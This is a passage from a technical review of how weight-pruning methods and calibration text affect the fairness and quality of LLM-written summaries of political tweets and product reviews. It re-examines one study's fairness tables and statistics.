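The two gradient methods look worse than Wanda here, but their scores are meant to limit damage to the model's predictions, which can't be measured from a single layer. In whole models, the methods that use calibration text have similar perplexities. For the Llama 2 model at 50% sparsity, Das and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.89 for GBLM-Pruner with the type of norm Huang and colleagues used, 6.92 for Wanda, 7.00 for SparseGPT and 7.09 for GBLM-Gradient. Magnitude pruning reached 16.03. Methods with nearly the same perplexity can thus remove different weights, so they could also differ in fairness.

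### A different calibration text

Now suppose the calibration text consists of complaints and inputs 1 and 2 swap activations, so that input 1 is strong and overlaps with input 3, while input 2 is weak. A new text would normally change the gradients too, but this example keeps them fixed to isolate the effect of the activations.

| Method | Removed after praise | Removed after complaints |
|---|---|---|
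| Magnitude | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 | no change |
| Wanda | 1.0, −0.6, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.3, −0.6, 0.9, 0.15 |
| SparseGPT | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.15 |
| GBLM-Gradient | 0.5, −0.6, 0.2, 0.15 | no change |
| GBLM-Pruner | 0.3, −0.6, 0.2, 0.15 | no change |

Wanda now keeps the 1.0 weight and removes the 0.9 weight, the largest for output 2, because the 0.9 weight's input has become weak. SparseGPT also removes the 0.9 weight, but it removes three weights from output 2 and only one from output 1, which Wanda cannot do because it compares weights within each row. GBLM-Pruner keeps the 0.9 weight because the gradient term raises its score just enough.

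Calibrating on one kind of text can therefore make pruning more damaging on other kinds. If Wanda prunes the layer using praise, the squared change in output 1 is 2.44 on praise but 26.44 on complaints, because the removed weight of 1.0 has a strong input on complaints. If an input is zero throughout the calibration text, its norm is also zero, and Wanda would remove its weights however large they were. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) raises a related concern about both SparseGPT and Wanda, that a small calibration set may not capture all of a model's knowledge.

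The problem is smaller in practice than in the example, since a real row has thousands of inputs and a real calibration set has thousands of tokens. When Das and colleagues pruned the same model five times, each time with a different random sample of web text, perplexity stayed between 6.86 and 6.89. But those samples came from one source, and perplexity is weak evidence of balance.

Huang and colleagues also used less calibration text than usual, shortening each item from 2,048 tokens to 512 because most of their collections of tweets and reviews were about that long. This should do little harm to Wanda. In Sun and colleagues' test, Wanda reached a perplexity of 7.66 with a single passage and 7.26 with 128, while SparseGPT's results worsened more when there was less text. One possible reason is that a norm is easier to estimate than the full table of overlaps that SparseGPT inverts.

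### Which methods are in use

Researchers still use Wanda and SparseGPT as the standard points of comparison. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose six methods to represent the field, of which only Wanda and SparseGPT remove individual weights. After they pruned an 8-billion-weight model by half and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, Wanda gave the highest average accuracy, at 68.1%, followed by SparseGPT at 67.5%.

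Many newer methods modify Wanda or SparseGPT. *PALS* (2026) keeps Wanda's score but removes a larger share of the weights from some layers than from others. Kodathala and Vunnam use a language model to set how much to remove from each layer, and then use Wanda's score to pick the weights. *QK-Wanda* (2026) links Wanda's pruning of two related matrices, the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier words the model attends to. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes the weights.

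Some recent methods still use gradients. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed within one section of the model at a time, which avoids a pass back through the whole network. *F-WANDA* (2026) adjusts Wanda's scores with a measure based on gradients. At 50% sparsity, a 7-billion-weight model pruned this way scored 1.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than with Wanda. Pruning took about 2.4 times as long as with Wanda but well under half as long as with SparseGPT.

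Software for engineers offers fewer pruning methods. NVIDIA's *weight_sparsity* documentation lists magnitude pruning and SparseGPT, and Microsoft's *Model Compression* guide includes SparseGPT with either scattered zeros or the 2:4 pattern. Wanda's popularity in research papers is therefore weak evidence about which method produced the pruned models that companies run.

### What the scores protect

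Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of their effect on the model's output. SparseGPT removes the weights whose removal should least change each layer's outputs on the calibration text, and Wanda does the same more crudely by ignoring correlations between inputs. GBLM-Gradient removes the weights that should matter least to the model's ability to predict that text, and GBLM-Pruner combines this criterion with Wanda's.

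None of these scores includes a term for groups. The methods that use calibration text combine the effects over all its tokens without recording whether a token came from praise or a complaint, so an error confined to one kind of text counts only as part of the total.

The example shows how this can matter even if the calibration set is balanced. Suppose it contains both the praise and the complaints, and the method has to remove one weight from output 1. Before any correction, the squared changes in the output would be:

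| Weight removed | On praise | On complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 26.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.09 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.50 |
| −0.6 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

Wanda removes the weight 0.3 because it has the lowest total, although nearly all of the damage falls on praise. SparseGPT also removes it. Removing −0.6 would do slightly more damage but divide it equally between the two sides. Adding the gap between the sides to the total would lead to removing −0.6 instead, because 0.3 would then score 2.34 + 2.16 = 4.50.

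Balancing the calibration set gives each side's errors the same weight in the total only if both sides supply the same amount of text, since longer reviews add more tokens. Even with equal weight, one side's errors can be larger than the other's.

The scores also don't directly measure how removing a weight changes the summary. Pruning may change a layer's outputs equally on praise and on complaints but have unequal effects on what the model writes. GBLM-Pruner's gradients are more closely related to the finished text, but Das and colleagues compute them from how well the model predicts the calibration text. If that text is a set of reviews, a model could predict the praise and the complaints equally well and still leave one of them out of its summary.

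A pruning score without a group term allows errors that hurt one side more than the other, but it does not make them inevitable or determine which side they would hurt. HGLA, which Huang and colleagues designed with fairness in mind, divides Wanda's score by the gradient and also lacks a group term. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) adds one to SparseGPT, using pairs of sentences that differ in the demographic group they mention.

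## How fairness changes with sparsity, task, model and pruning method

Huang and colleagues conclude that summaries generally become less fair as pruning removes more weights. Their results support this most clearly for Llama 3 on product reviews, although even there one pruning method shows the opposite trend. In the rest of the study, the changes are mostly small, the fairness measures often give conflicting results, and two of the published tables contradict each other.

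### The experiment

The three models are TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), Gemma (2 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Gemma is instruction-tuned, meaning its developers trained it further to follow requests. TinyLlama and Llama 3 are base models, which have only learned to continue a text. When the prompt ends with "The summary of the reviews is:", a base model writes a summary because a summary would plausibly come next. Since the models differ in training as well as size, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

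Each test collection for the political task contains 30 tweets from FairSumm, a dataset that labels tweets by political leaning. Each collection for the review task contains eight Amazon reviews of 30 to 120 words each. The paper describes 100 of these balanced collections per task.

Huang and colleagues pruned each model with four standard methods (SparseGPT, Wanda, GBLM-Pruner and GBLM-Gradient) at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity, using seven calibration sets for each task. This produced 672 pruned models, not counting those pruned with HGLA. They plot averages but print only the individual scores. The averages below are calculated from those scores, and each covers the seven calibration sets unless the text says otherwise. A positive number means the pruned model was fairer than the unpruned one.

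The separate quality tests use political tweets from a dataset called MOS and product reviews from two others, FewSum and AmaSum.

### How much quality the models lose

Huang and colleagues first pruned the models with randomly chosen calibration text and scored the summaries with BERTScore and ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words. Magnitude pruning made Gemma's and Llama 3's summaries much worse once sparsity passed 20%, but not TinyLlama's. At 50% sparsity, most of the other methods also damaged the summaries. SparseGPT preserved quality best, except on Gemma's review summaries. The fairness tests therefore leave out magnitude pruning and stop at 40% sparsity.

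The 40% limit does not guarantee good summaries, however. When Llama 3 was pruned with Wanda, its review summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.19 at 10% and 20% sparsity, but only about 0.15 at 30% and 0.12 at 40%. Scores fell similarly with the two GBLM methods, while with SparseGPT they stayed at about 0.2. TinyLlama's review summaries scored between 0.22 and 0.23 with most methods.

Llama 3 had the largest changes in fairness. It also had the lowest quality scores on both tasks, even after light pruning, despite being by far the largest of the three models. Its lack of instruction tuning may partly explain the low scores, though TinyLlama also lacks it.

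### The slant before pruning

All three unpruned models favoured left-leaning tweets and positive reviews. The size of these preferences is harder to determine because the paper prints the same three starting values above all its fairness tables: 0.496 for Llama 3, 0.785 for Gemma and 0.382 for TinyLlama.

These values fit only SPD on reviews. They can't be UER scores, because UER cannot exceed 0.25 when the source is evenly split between two groups. The worst possible summary underrepresents one group by 0.5 and the other by 0, which averages 0.25. They also can't be BUR scores on tweets. One pruned version of Gemma has an unfair rate 0.393 higher than the unpruned model's, so an unpruned rate of 0.785 would put the pruned model's rate at about 1.18, above the maximum of 1.

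The starting SPD on tweets can be worked out from two other tables. One gives the improvement after pruning and the other gives the pruned model's raw score, on a scale that halves the difference between the sides. So:

starting SPD = improvement + 2 × size of the raw score

For Llama 3 pruned with left-leaning calibration text, the calculation gives −0.081 + 2 × 0.134 = 0.187 for SparseGPT and −0.132 + 2 × 0.160 = 0.188 for Wanda. Most of the 10% results give nearly the same value, which is good evidence that it is right.

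| Unpruned model | SPD on tweets | Left-leaning share | SPD on reviews | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.09 | 54% | 0.38 | 69% |
| Gemma | 0.27 | 64% | 0.79 | 89% |
| Llama 3 | 0.19 | 59% | 0.50 | 75% |

The SPD values in this table show the size of the slant but not its direction. The table also omits the starting levels of BUR and UER, so readers can't convert a rise of five percentage points in the unfair rate into a relative increase.

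The slant is much stronger on reviews than on tweets. Some of it may come from the classifier, which counts lukewarm sentences as positive. But that is unlikely to fully explain a summary that is 89% favourable when half the reviews are critical.

The starting slant also limits how much a model's measured fairness can improve or worsen after pruning. TinyLlama's SPD on tweets can improve by at most 0.09 but could worsen by 0.91, while Gemma's on reviews could improve by 0.785 and worsen by only 0.215. If pruning changed a model's slant at random, it would tend to look harmful on tweets and helpful on reviews, which may by itself explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

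### Two tables that disagree

For tweets, the table of improvements and the table of raw scores mostly disagree above 10% sparsity. For example, after GBLM-Pruner removed 40% of Llama 3's weights using balanced calibration text, the table of improvements shows a change of −0.456, which implies that about 82% of the average summary came from one side. The raw score is −0.129, which implies 63%. For reviews, the two tables agree mainly in the first line of the 10% results.

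Other entries are also doubtful. For Llama 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda with left-leaning calibration text has an improvement of 0.183 in the appendix but a change of −0.183 in the body of the paper. The raw score fits the negative figure better but does not match it either. TinyLlama has one improvement of 0.138 on tweets, which is larger than its starting slant.

The paper doesn't show which table is right, so the safest course is to calculate the averages from each and rely on the findings that appear in both. This works fairly well for reviews, but for tweets it removes most of the apparent effect of sparsity.

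### Product reviews

In the table below, the first four columns of figures are average SPD improvements from the main table. The fifth is the 40% figure recalculated from the raw scores. The last is the improvement in BUR at 40%, so −0.06 means the unfair rate rose by six percentage points.

| Model and method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40%, from raw scores | BUR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
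| Llama 3, SparseGPT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3, Wanda | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3, GBLM-Pruner | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3, GBLM-Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Gemma, SparseGPT | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
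| Gemma, GBLM-Pruner | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, GBLM-Gradient | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| TinyLlama, SparseGPT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| TinyLlama, Wanda | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TinyLlama, GBLM-Pruner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| TinyLlama, GBLM-Gradient | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

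The study's clearest result is for Llama 3. Light pruning made its review summaries a little more balanced under all four methods, but their effects differed at higher sparsity. With SparseGPT the improvement lasted to 40% sparsity, where the favourable share of the average summary was about 70%, down from 75% before pruning. With GBLM-Pruner that share rose to about 82% according to the main table, or 78% according to the raw scores. BUR, which compares texts directly and doesn't use the sentence classifier, ranks the methods in almost the same order. Since the three calculations agree, the difference between these pruned models is probably real.

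Under Wanda and the GBLM methods, Llama 3's fairness dropped between 20% and 30% sparsity, the same range in which its ROUGE-1 scores, a measure of summary quality, began to fall. SparseGPT preserved both fairness and quality. Anyone who checked the quality of these summaries would have had a reason to reject the less fair models, even without measuring fairness.

TinyLlama's results depend on the fairness measure. As sparsity rose, its review summaries became steadily more balanced by SPD under Wanda and both GBLM methods, but by BUR the GBLM versions produced five to seven percentage points more unfair summaries at 40% sparsity than the unpruned model. With SparseGPT, SPD barely changed, while the share of unfair summaries fell by six percentage points.

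Both measures could be correct, since slants in opposite directions cancel out in the average SPD but not in BUR. A shopper reading one slanted summary isn't helped by an opposite slant on another product's page, so BUR is the better guide here. Alternatively, the classifier and the text-matching measures may depend on different features of the writing.

Gemma had the strongest slant before pruning, towards praise, and its slant changed least of any model's when these methods removed up to two fifths of its weights. Its largest average change in the main table, −0.06, raises the favourable share of its summaries from about 89% to 92%. Its unfair rate stayed within about two percentage points of the original, except for some odd GBLM-Pruner results at 10% sparsity that also affect the other models.

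### Political tweets

The columns below have the same meaning as in the table for reviews.

| Model and method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40%, from raw scores | BUR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SparseGPT | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3, Wanda | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3, GBLM-Pruner | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
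| Llama 3, GBLM-Gradient | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gemma, SparseGPT | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gemma, Wanda | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, GBLM-Pruner | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gemma, GBLM-Gradient | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| TinyLlama, SparseGPT | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
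| TinyLlama, Wanda | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| TinyLlama, GBLM-Pruner | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| TinyLlama, GBLM-Gradient | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Llama 3 again appears to become less fair under three of the four methods, although the decline under Wanda is weaker than it looks. The average change of −0.21 at 40% sparsity depends heavily on a single calibration set, for which the change is −0.632. Without that set the average is −0.13, about the same as at 10%. The rise to 0.06 at 30% is also doubtful, because that average includes the figure of 0.183 that has the opposite sign elsewhere in the paper. With the sign reversed, the average falls to 0.01.

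The large losses under GBLM-Pruner also come from only some of the calibration sets, and the models pruned with those sets produced poor summaries. Three of Llama 3's seven versions at 40% sparsity had ROUGE-1 scores below 0.17, and their SPD changed by between −0.41 and −0.48. The other four scored above 0.19, and their changes ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. TinyLlama shows the same pattern. Its two lowest-scoring versions, at about 0.17, changed by −0.52 and −0.35, while its highest-scoring version hardly changed.

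This pattern suggests that the large SPD losses occurred mostly in models that pruning had badly damaged, but it doesn't show that those models favoured one political side. If the classifier gives most of a damaged model's broken sentences the same label, the model will look strongly biased. For the Llama 3 version whose SPD changed by −0.456, UER improved by 0.010. If the summaries had really moved from a 59–41 split to an 82–18 split, UER should have risen sharply.

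The raw scores show no such losses. Llama 3's average SPD across the four methods is 0.30 at 10% sparsity and 0.29 at 40%. Gemma's goes from 0.32 to 0.31 and TinyLlama's from 0.08 to 0.09. Pruning the first 10% of the weights changed the slant somewhat, at least in Llama 3 and Gemma, but it then stayed about the same up to 40%.

This is a strange pattern for pruning to cause, but an unusual baseline could produce it. Huang and colleagues report a single baseline value for each model and compare every pruned version with it. If the unpruned Llama 3 happened to write a relatively balanced set of summaries, all its pruned versions would look worse by a similar amount. Averaging over calibration sets doesn't remove this error, because they share the same baseline.

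TinyLlama's UER results raise the same suspicion in the other direction. On tweets, 110 of its 112 versions pruned by standard methods had a better UER than the unpruned model. The average improvement was about 0.01 at both 10% and 40% sparsity. Pruning may have a small benefit that does not grow with sparsity, but it is at least as plausible that the unpruned model's summaries were unusually unbalanced by chance. Running the unpruned models several times, with different test collections, would help settle this.

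### Does more pruning mean less fairness?

Comparing results at 10% and 40% sparsity gives little support to the idea that fairness generally falls as sparsity rises. Of the 24 combinations of three models, two tasks and four standard methods, only 13 are less fair at 40% than at 10% by SPD, 13 by BUR and 9 by UER. The counts don't reflect how large each change is.

Averages over all models and standard methods do not show a steady decline either.

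| Average improvement | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD, tweets | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| BUR, tweets | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| SPD, reviews | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BUR, reviews | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

On tweets, SPD was worst and BUR was best at 40% sparsity. On reviews, both measures were best at 20% and worst at 40%, which fits the paper's claim better, but these averages don't show Llama 3's decline or TinyLlama's conflicting results.

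Some odd results at 10% sparsity also distort the comparison. When GBLM-Pruner removed 10% of Gemma's weights using one-sided political tweets, the unfair rate rose by 39 percentage points. At 20% sparsity, it rose by only three to six points. Llama 3 shows a similar spike on both tasks, Gemma has a smaller one on reviews, and TinyLlama has one on tweets. The quality and SPD scores for the same settings look normal. An error in these runs seems likely, because it's hard to see why removing 20% of the weights would do so much less harm than removing 10%. Leaving out the odd results raises the number of combinations that got worse from 13 to 14 for BUR and from 9 to 10 for UER.

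The claim that fairness falls as sparsity rises could be true of the largest losses without being true in general. Most of the very bad SPD scores occur at 40% sparsity. A company choosing a pruned model may care more about avoiding those scores than about the average, and it would be right to treat 40% as riskier than 10%. That doesn't mean a model pruned by 20% is reliably less fair than one pruned by 10%.

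### Cases where quality holds but fairness falls

Huang and colleagues warn that a pruned model can keep its quality while its summaries become less fair. Their results include a few possible cases of this.

For Llama 3 summarizing tweets after SparseGPT pruning, ROUGE-1 stayed near 0.22 and BERTScore barely moved between 10% and 20% sparsity, but the average change in SPD went from −0.07 to −0.18. This suggests a loss of fairness, but the other measures do not confirm it. BUR and UER both improved slightly over the same interval, and the change in SPD at 20% calculated from the raw scores is only −0.09.

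TinyLlama, pruned with GBLM-Pruner and tested on reviews, is a better example. Between 10% and 40% sparsity, its ROUGE-1 fell only from about 0.23 to 0.22, and its BERTScore stayed around 0.85. Its unfair rate was less than one percentage point above the unpruned model's at 10% sparsity, but more than five points above it at 40%. The rate was higher at 40% than at 10% for six of the seven calibration sets. Even this case is not conclusive, because SPD moved in the opposite direction and the quality scores were measured on different reviews.

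Outside summarisation, the evidence for this kind of hidden harm is stronger. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), using Wanda to remove half the weights of the 7-billion-weight model Mistral raised perplexity by 3.5%, which would pass most checks, but raised a social bias score by 83.7%. That score measures bias in a model's answers, so it doesn't show whether critical reviews will disappear from a summary. The finding still makes the few such cases in the summarisation results worth following up.

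### Which standard method is fairest?

Averaging each method's changes over the three models and two tasks gives the following results at 40% sparsity.

| Method | SPD, main table | SPD, from raw scores | BUR | UER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | −0.005 | −0.015 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Wanda | −0.013 | −0.012 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| GBLM-Pruner | −0.079 | −0.017 | −0.013 | 0.002 |
| GBLM-Gradient | −0.074 | −0.017 | −0.034 | 0.000 |

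On average, SparseGPT and Wanda left fairness almost unchanged. The raw scores of all four methods are within 0.005 of each other, although the GBLM methods look clearly worse in the main SPD table. The difference in BUR is smaller than in that table, with GBLM-Gradient adding about three percentage points to the unfair rate. UER is nearly the same for all four methods.

The averages hide some large differences between models. SparseGPT was the best standard method for Llama 3 on reviews but, by SPD, the worst for Gemma on the same task. The Llama 3 result therefore doesn't guarantee that SparseGPT would help with another model.

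Huang and colleagues report standard deviations showing that SparseGPT's results varied less across sparsity levels than Wanda's on all four fairness measures and both tasks, although they describe Wanda as the more stable method. For SPD on tweets, for example, the standard deviation was 0.107 for SparseGPT and 0.148 for Wanda. A stable method can still be consistently slanted, but the outcome of pruning with it is easier to predict.

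Human readers also favoured SparseGPT and Wanda in a small test. They compared pairs of review summaries from versions of TinyLlama at 30% sparsity and chose the one whose balance was closer to that of the reviews. Among the standard methods, SparseGPT came first, followed by Wanda, GBLM-Pruner and GBLM-Gradient. In the same setting, SparseGPT and Wanda are also slightly ahead on BUR, whereas GBLM-Pruner is first on SPD and SparseGPT is last. Each method was in only a few dozen comparisons, so the readers' exact ranking is uncertain, but the result is another reason to prefer BUR where the two measures disagree about TinyLlama's review summaries.

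### Differences between models

Measured by BUR on tweets, Llama 3 and Gemma usually produced more unfair summaries after pruning, while TinyLlama usually produced fewer. On reviews, Llama 3 changed most in SPD. With only three models that all differ in size, developer and instruction tuning, it's impossible to say which of these matters. Testing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model at several sizes would be a much better way to find out.

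The three models are also old, all dating from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The same researchers returned to opinion summaries in *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025), but they tried to make the summaries fairer by changing the prompt and did not prune the models. Prompts that framed the opinions in terms of frequencies improved fairness, especially in larger models. It is not known whether such prompts still work after pruning, which matters in practice because changing a prompt takes far less effort than choosing new weights to remove. In 2026, Proskurina and colleagues pruned nine language models, including instruction-tuned ones, but tested them on question answering.

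## Whether the calibration text matters as much as the pruning method

Huang and colleagues conclude that the pruning method affects fairness more than the calibration text does. Their scores support this for product reviews but not for political tweets. All their calibration sets contain the same kind of text as the test set, so the result is weak evidence about calibration text in general.

### The seven calibration sets

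For each task, Huang and colleagues built seven calibration sets of 128 collections each. They chose the collections for four sets based on the opinions in them, and for the other three based on the summaries the unpruned model wrote from them.

| Calibration set | Collections it contains | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided (two sets) | Opinions from one side only, such as only negative reviews | Whether the slant depends on which side the model reads during pruning |
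| Balanced input | Equal numbers from each side, such as four positive and four negative reviews of one product | Whether balanced text keeps summaries balanced |
| Mixed input | Half one-sided collections, half balanced ones | Whether some one-sided text undoes the effect of balanced text |
| Biased output | Collections whose summaries came entirely from one side (SPD of 1 or −1) | Whether text that triggers a slant changes it |
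| Fair output | Collections whose summaries were evenly split (SPD of 0) | Whether text that the model already handles fairly protects fairness |
| Mixed output | Half from each of the two kinds above | Whether a combination behaves differently |

To build the output-based sets, they assembled 50,000 random collections, had the unpruned model summarise each one, and sampled by SPD. The summaries only determined which collections to use. The calibration text was tweets or reviews, so the model never processed a summary during pruning.

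Choosing by SPD probably gives the biased set more than its share of collections that lead to very short summaries, because a one-sentence summary always scores 1 or −1 and a summary with an odd number of sentences can never score 0. The random collections may also have been uneven to begin with. If seven of eight reviews in a collection are favourable, an entirely favourable summary is only slightly unfair, and the "biased output" set would partly be another one-sided set.

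The 512-token limit could also make the balanced sets unbalanced. Eight 120-word reviews together are more than twice that long, and truncating them would remove the later reviews, whichever side they came from.

### What calibration text does to quality

Williams and Aletras (2023) ran the first large study of calibration text, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They drew ten separate sets from each of five sources, including web pages, news and Wikipedia, and used them to prune or quantise nine models. Drawing several sets from each source let them separate the effect of the source from random variation between sets.

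The random choice of calibration text could greatly affect accuracy on a single task. When Vicuna, a 7-billion-weight model, was pruned with SparseGPT using ten different sets of news articles, perplexity hardly varied, but accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. Averages over many tasks were steadier. For a Llama model of the same size, average accuracy ranged from 52.0% with Wikipedia to 54.0% with the best web text, while samples from the same source had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. With Wanda, another pruning method, average accuracies for the five sources were within 0.5 points of each other.

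Williams and Aletras suggested that the compression method may matter more than the calibration text. This rests mainly on comparing pruning with quantisation, which damages a model much less, so it is weak evidence that the choice of pruning method matters more than the text.

Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, compared pruning methods more directly. They removed half the weights of a Llama 2 model, calibrating with three samples from each of four sources of general text. On average, SparseGPT was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than Wanda. Changing the source moved accuracy by up to 2.0 points with Wanda and 0.7 with SparseGPT, so the method mattered slightly more. The format of the text could matter far more than its source or the pruning method. Filling each calibration item with solved maths problems, instead of one unsolved problem and padding,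 raised average accuracy by 17.5 points.

Later work found larger effects from the subject of the calibration text. He, Yin and colleagues pruned Llama 3 by half with SparseGPT in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025). Calibrating on maths questions instead of Wikipedia raised the model's maths score from 19.2% to 23.6%. Using Wanda instead of SparseGPT, with the same Wikipedia text, changed the score by only 0.7 points. They also cite *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the source of the calibration text can matter more than the compression method.

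The choice of calibration text matters more as pruning removes more weights. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* measures how much of its original ability a Llama model keeps after pruning, averaged over four areas including maths and coding. With SparseGPT, an even mixture of texts from the four areas beat general web text by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity, 9.6 at 40% and 18.8 at 60%. With Wanda at 60%, the gap between the best and worst of the main calibration sets was only 4.4 points. The effect is probably larger with SparseGPT because it also uses the text to adjust the surviving weights.

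An average score can hide most of the damage from pruning. At 60% sparsity, the model pruned with SparseGPT kept 0.4% of its coding ability when calibrated on web text and 52.3% when calibrated on the even mixture, but the two versions' scores on commonsense questions differed by less than three points.

Recognising sentiment is probably the tested ability closest to summarising reviews. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that a pruned model's accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews depends heavily on the calibration text, whereas its ability to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing does not. A model that can't reliably distinguish praise from complaints will have difficulty balancing them, but accurate classification doesn't guarantee a balanced summary.

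### Why the fairness result could differ

The studies of quality compare very different texts, such as web pages and maths problems, whereas Huang and colleagues compare tweets with other tweets and reviews with other reviews. Political tweets from opposite sides are similar in length, vocabulary and style, so they probably produce similar activations in most of the network. Changing the balance between them could therefore have a small effect even if replacing them with another kind of text had a large one.

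General web text is the obvious alternative to reviews as calibration text, and it is the default for pruning according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). Huang and colleagues didn't test the fairness of models pruned with web text, so their results don't show whether switching from web text to reviews would make a company's summaries fairer.

Adding summaries to the calibration text is another untested option. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and finds that the models' own reasoning makes the best calibration text. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers, the benefit disappeared. By analogy, calibrating on reviews followed by balanced summaries might protect the weights that matter for writing such summaries, which reviews alone may not do.

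### The published comparison

Huang and colleagues support their claim with two sets of standard deviations. To measure the effect of calibration text, they calculate the standard deviation of each pruning method's scores across calibration sets, then average over the methods. To measure the effect of the pruning method, they calculate the standard deviation across methods for each calibration set, then average over the sets. The table titled "Across Pruning Methods" shows the variation across calibration sets, and the other table, whose title is also misleading, shows the variation across methods.

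| Average standard deviation | Across methods | Across calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, tweets | 0.148 | 0.130 |
| SPD, reviews | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| BUR, tweets | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| BUR, reviews | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| UER, tweets | 0.0064 | 0.0057 |
| UER, reviews | 0.0038 | 0.0031 |
| SOF, tweets | 0.0038 | 0.0035 |
| SOF, reviews | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The spread across methods is larger in seven rows and equal in the last. Huang and colleagues call it "substantially larger", but the difference is only 9–14% on tweets. On reviews, the difference reaches 40% for SPD and about 23% for BUR and UER. Huang and colleagues do not test whether differences of this size could arise by chance.

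The figures also appear to cover only one of the three models. For example, SparseGPT's spread on tweets is 0.1065, which equals the standard deviation of its 28 SPD scores for Llama 3. Those scores come from seven calibration sets at four sparsity levels, so the spread includes any change in fairness between 10% and 40% sparsity as well as the effect of the calibration text.

This mixing can reverse a result. At 40% sparsity alone, Llama 3's SPD scores on reviews vary much more across calibration texts with SparseGPT (0.070) than with Wanda (0.028), as the research on quality would predict. The published figures show the opposite order (0.048 for SparseGPT and 0.060 for Wanda), mainly because Wanda's fairness fell as sparsity rose.

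The SPD figures also depend on HGLA, whose scores seem to mix two scales. Without HGLA, the difference nearly disappears on tweets, where the spread is 0.140 across methods and 0.139 across calibration sets. It also shrinks on reviews, where the spreads are 0.084 and 0.072. The BUR figures include the suspicious jumps in GBLM-Pruner's unfair rate at 10% sparsity.

### The same scores at one sparsity level

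The individual scores allow a better comparison. At a given sparsity, each model has 28 BUR scores per task, one for each pairing of the four standard methods with the seven calibration sets. If either factor matters, average scores should differ between its options. An analysis of variance calculates how much of the total variation is explained by differences between methods and how much by differences between calibration sets. The rest comes from chance and from particular pairings of method and text.

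The percentages below come from such an analysis. By chance alone, the methods would get about 11% and the calibration sets about 22%, because there are more sets than methods.

| Model and task | Method, 30% sparsity | Calibration set, 30% sparsity | Method, 40% sparsity | Calibration set, 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, reviews | 79% | 6% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, reviews | 45% | 12% | 28% | 13% |
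| TinyLlama, reviews | 44% | 16% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3, tweets | 21% | 21% | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma, tweets | 10% | 27% | 26% | 18% |
| TinyLlama, tweets | 32% | 22% | 22% | 48% |

For every model tested on reviews, the pruning method explains more of the variation in fairness than the calibration text does, and the calibration text explains no more than expected by chance. The published standard deviations are weaker evidence that the method matters more. Much of the method's effect comes from the difference between SparseGPT and the two GBLM methods, so the choice matters less if it is only between SparseGPT and Wanda.

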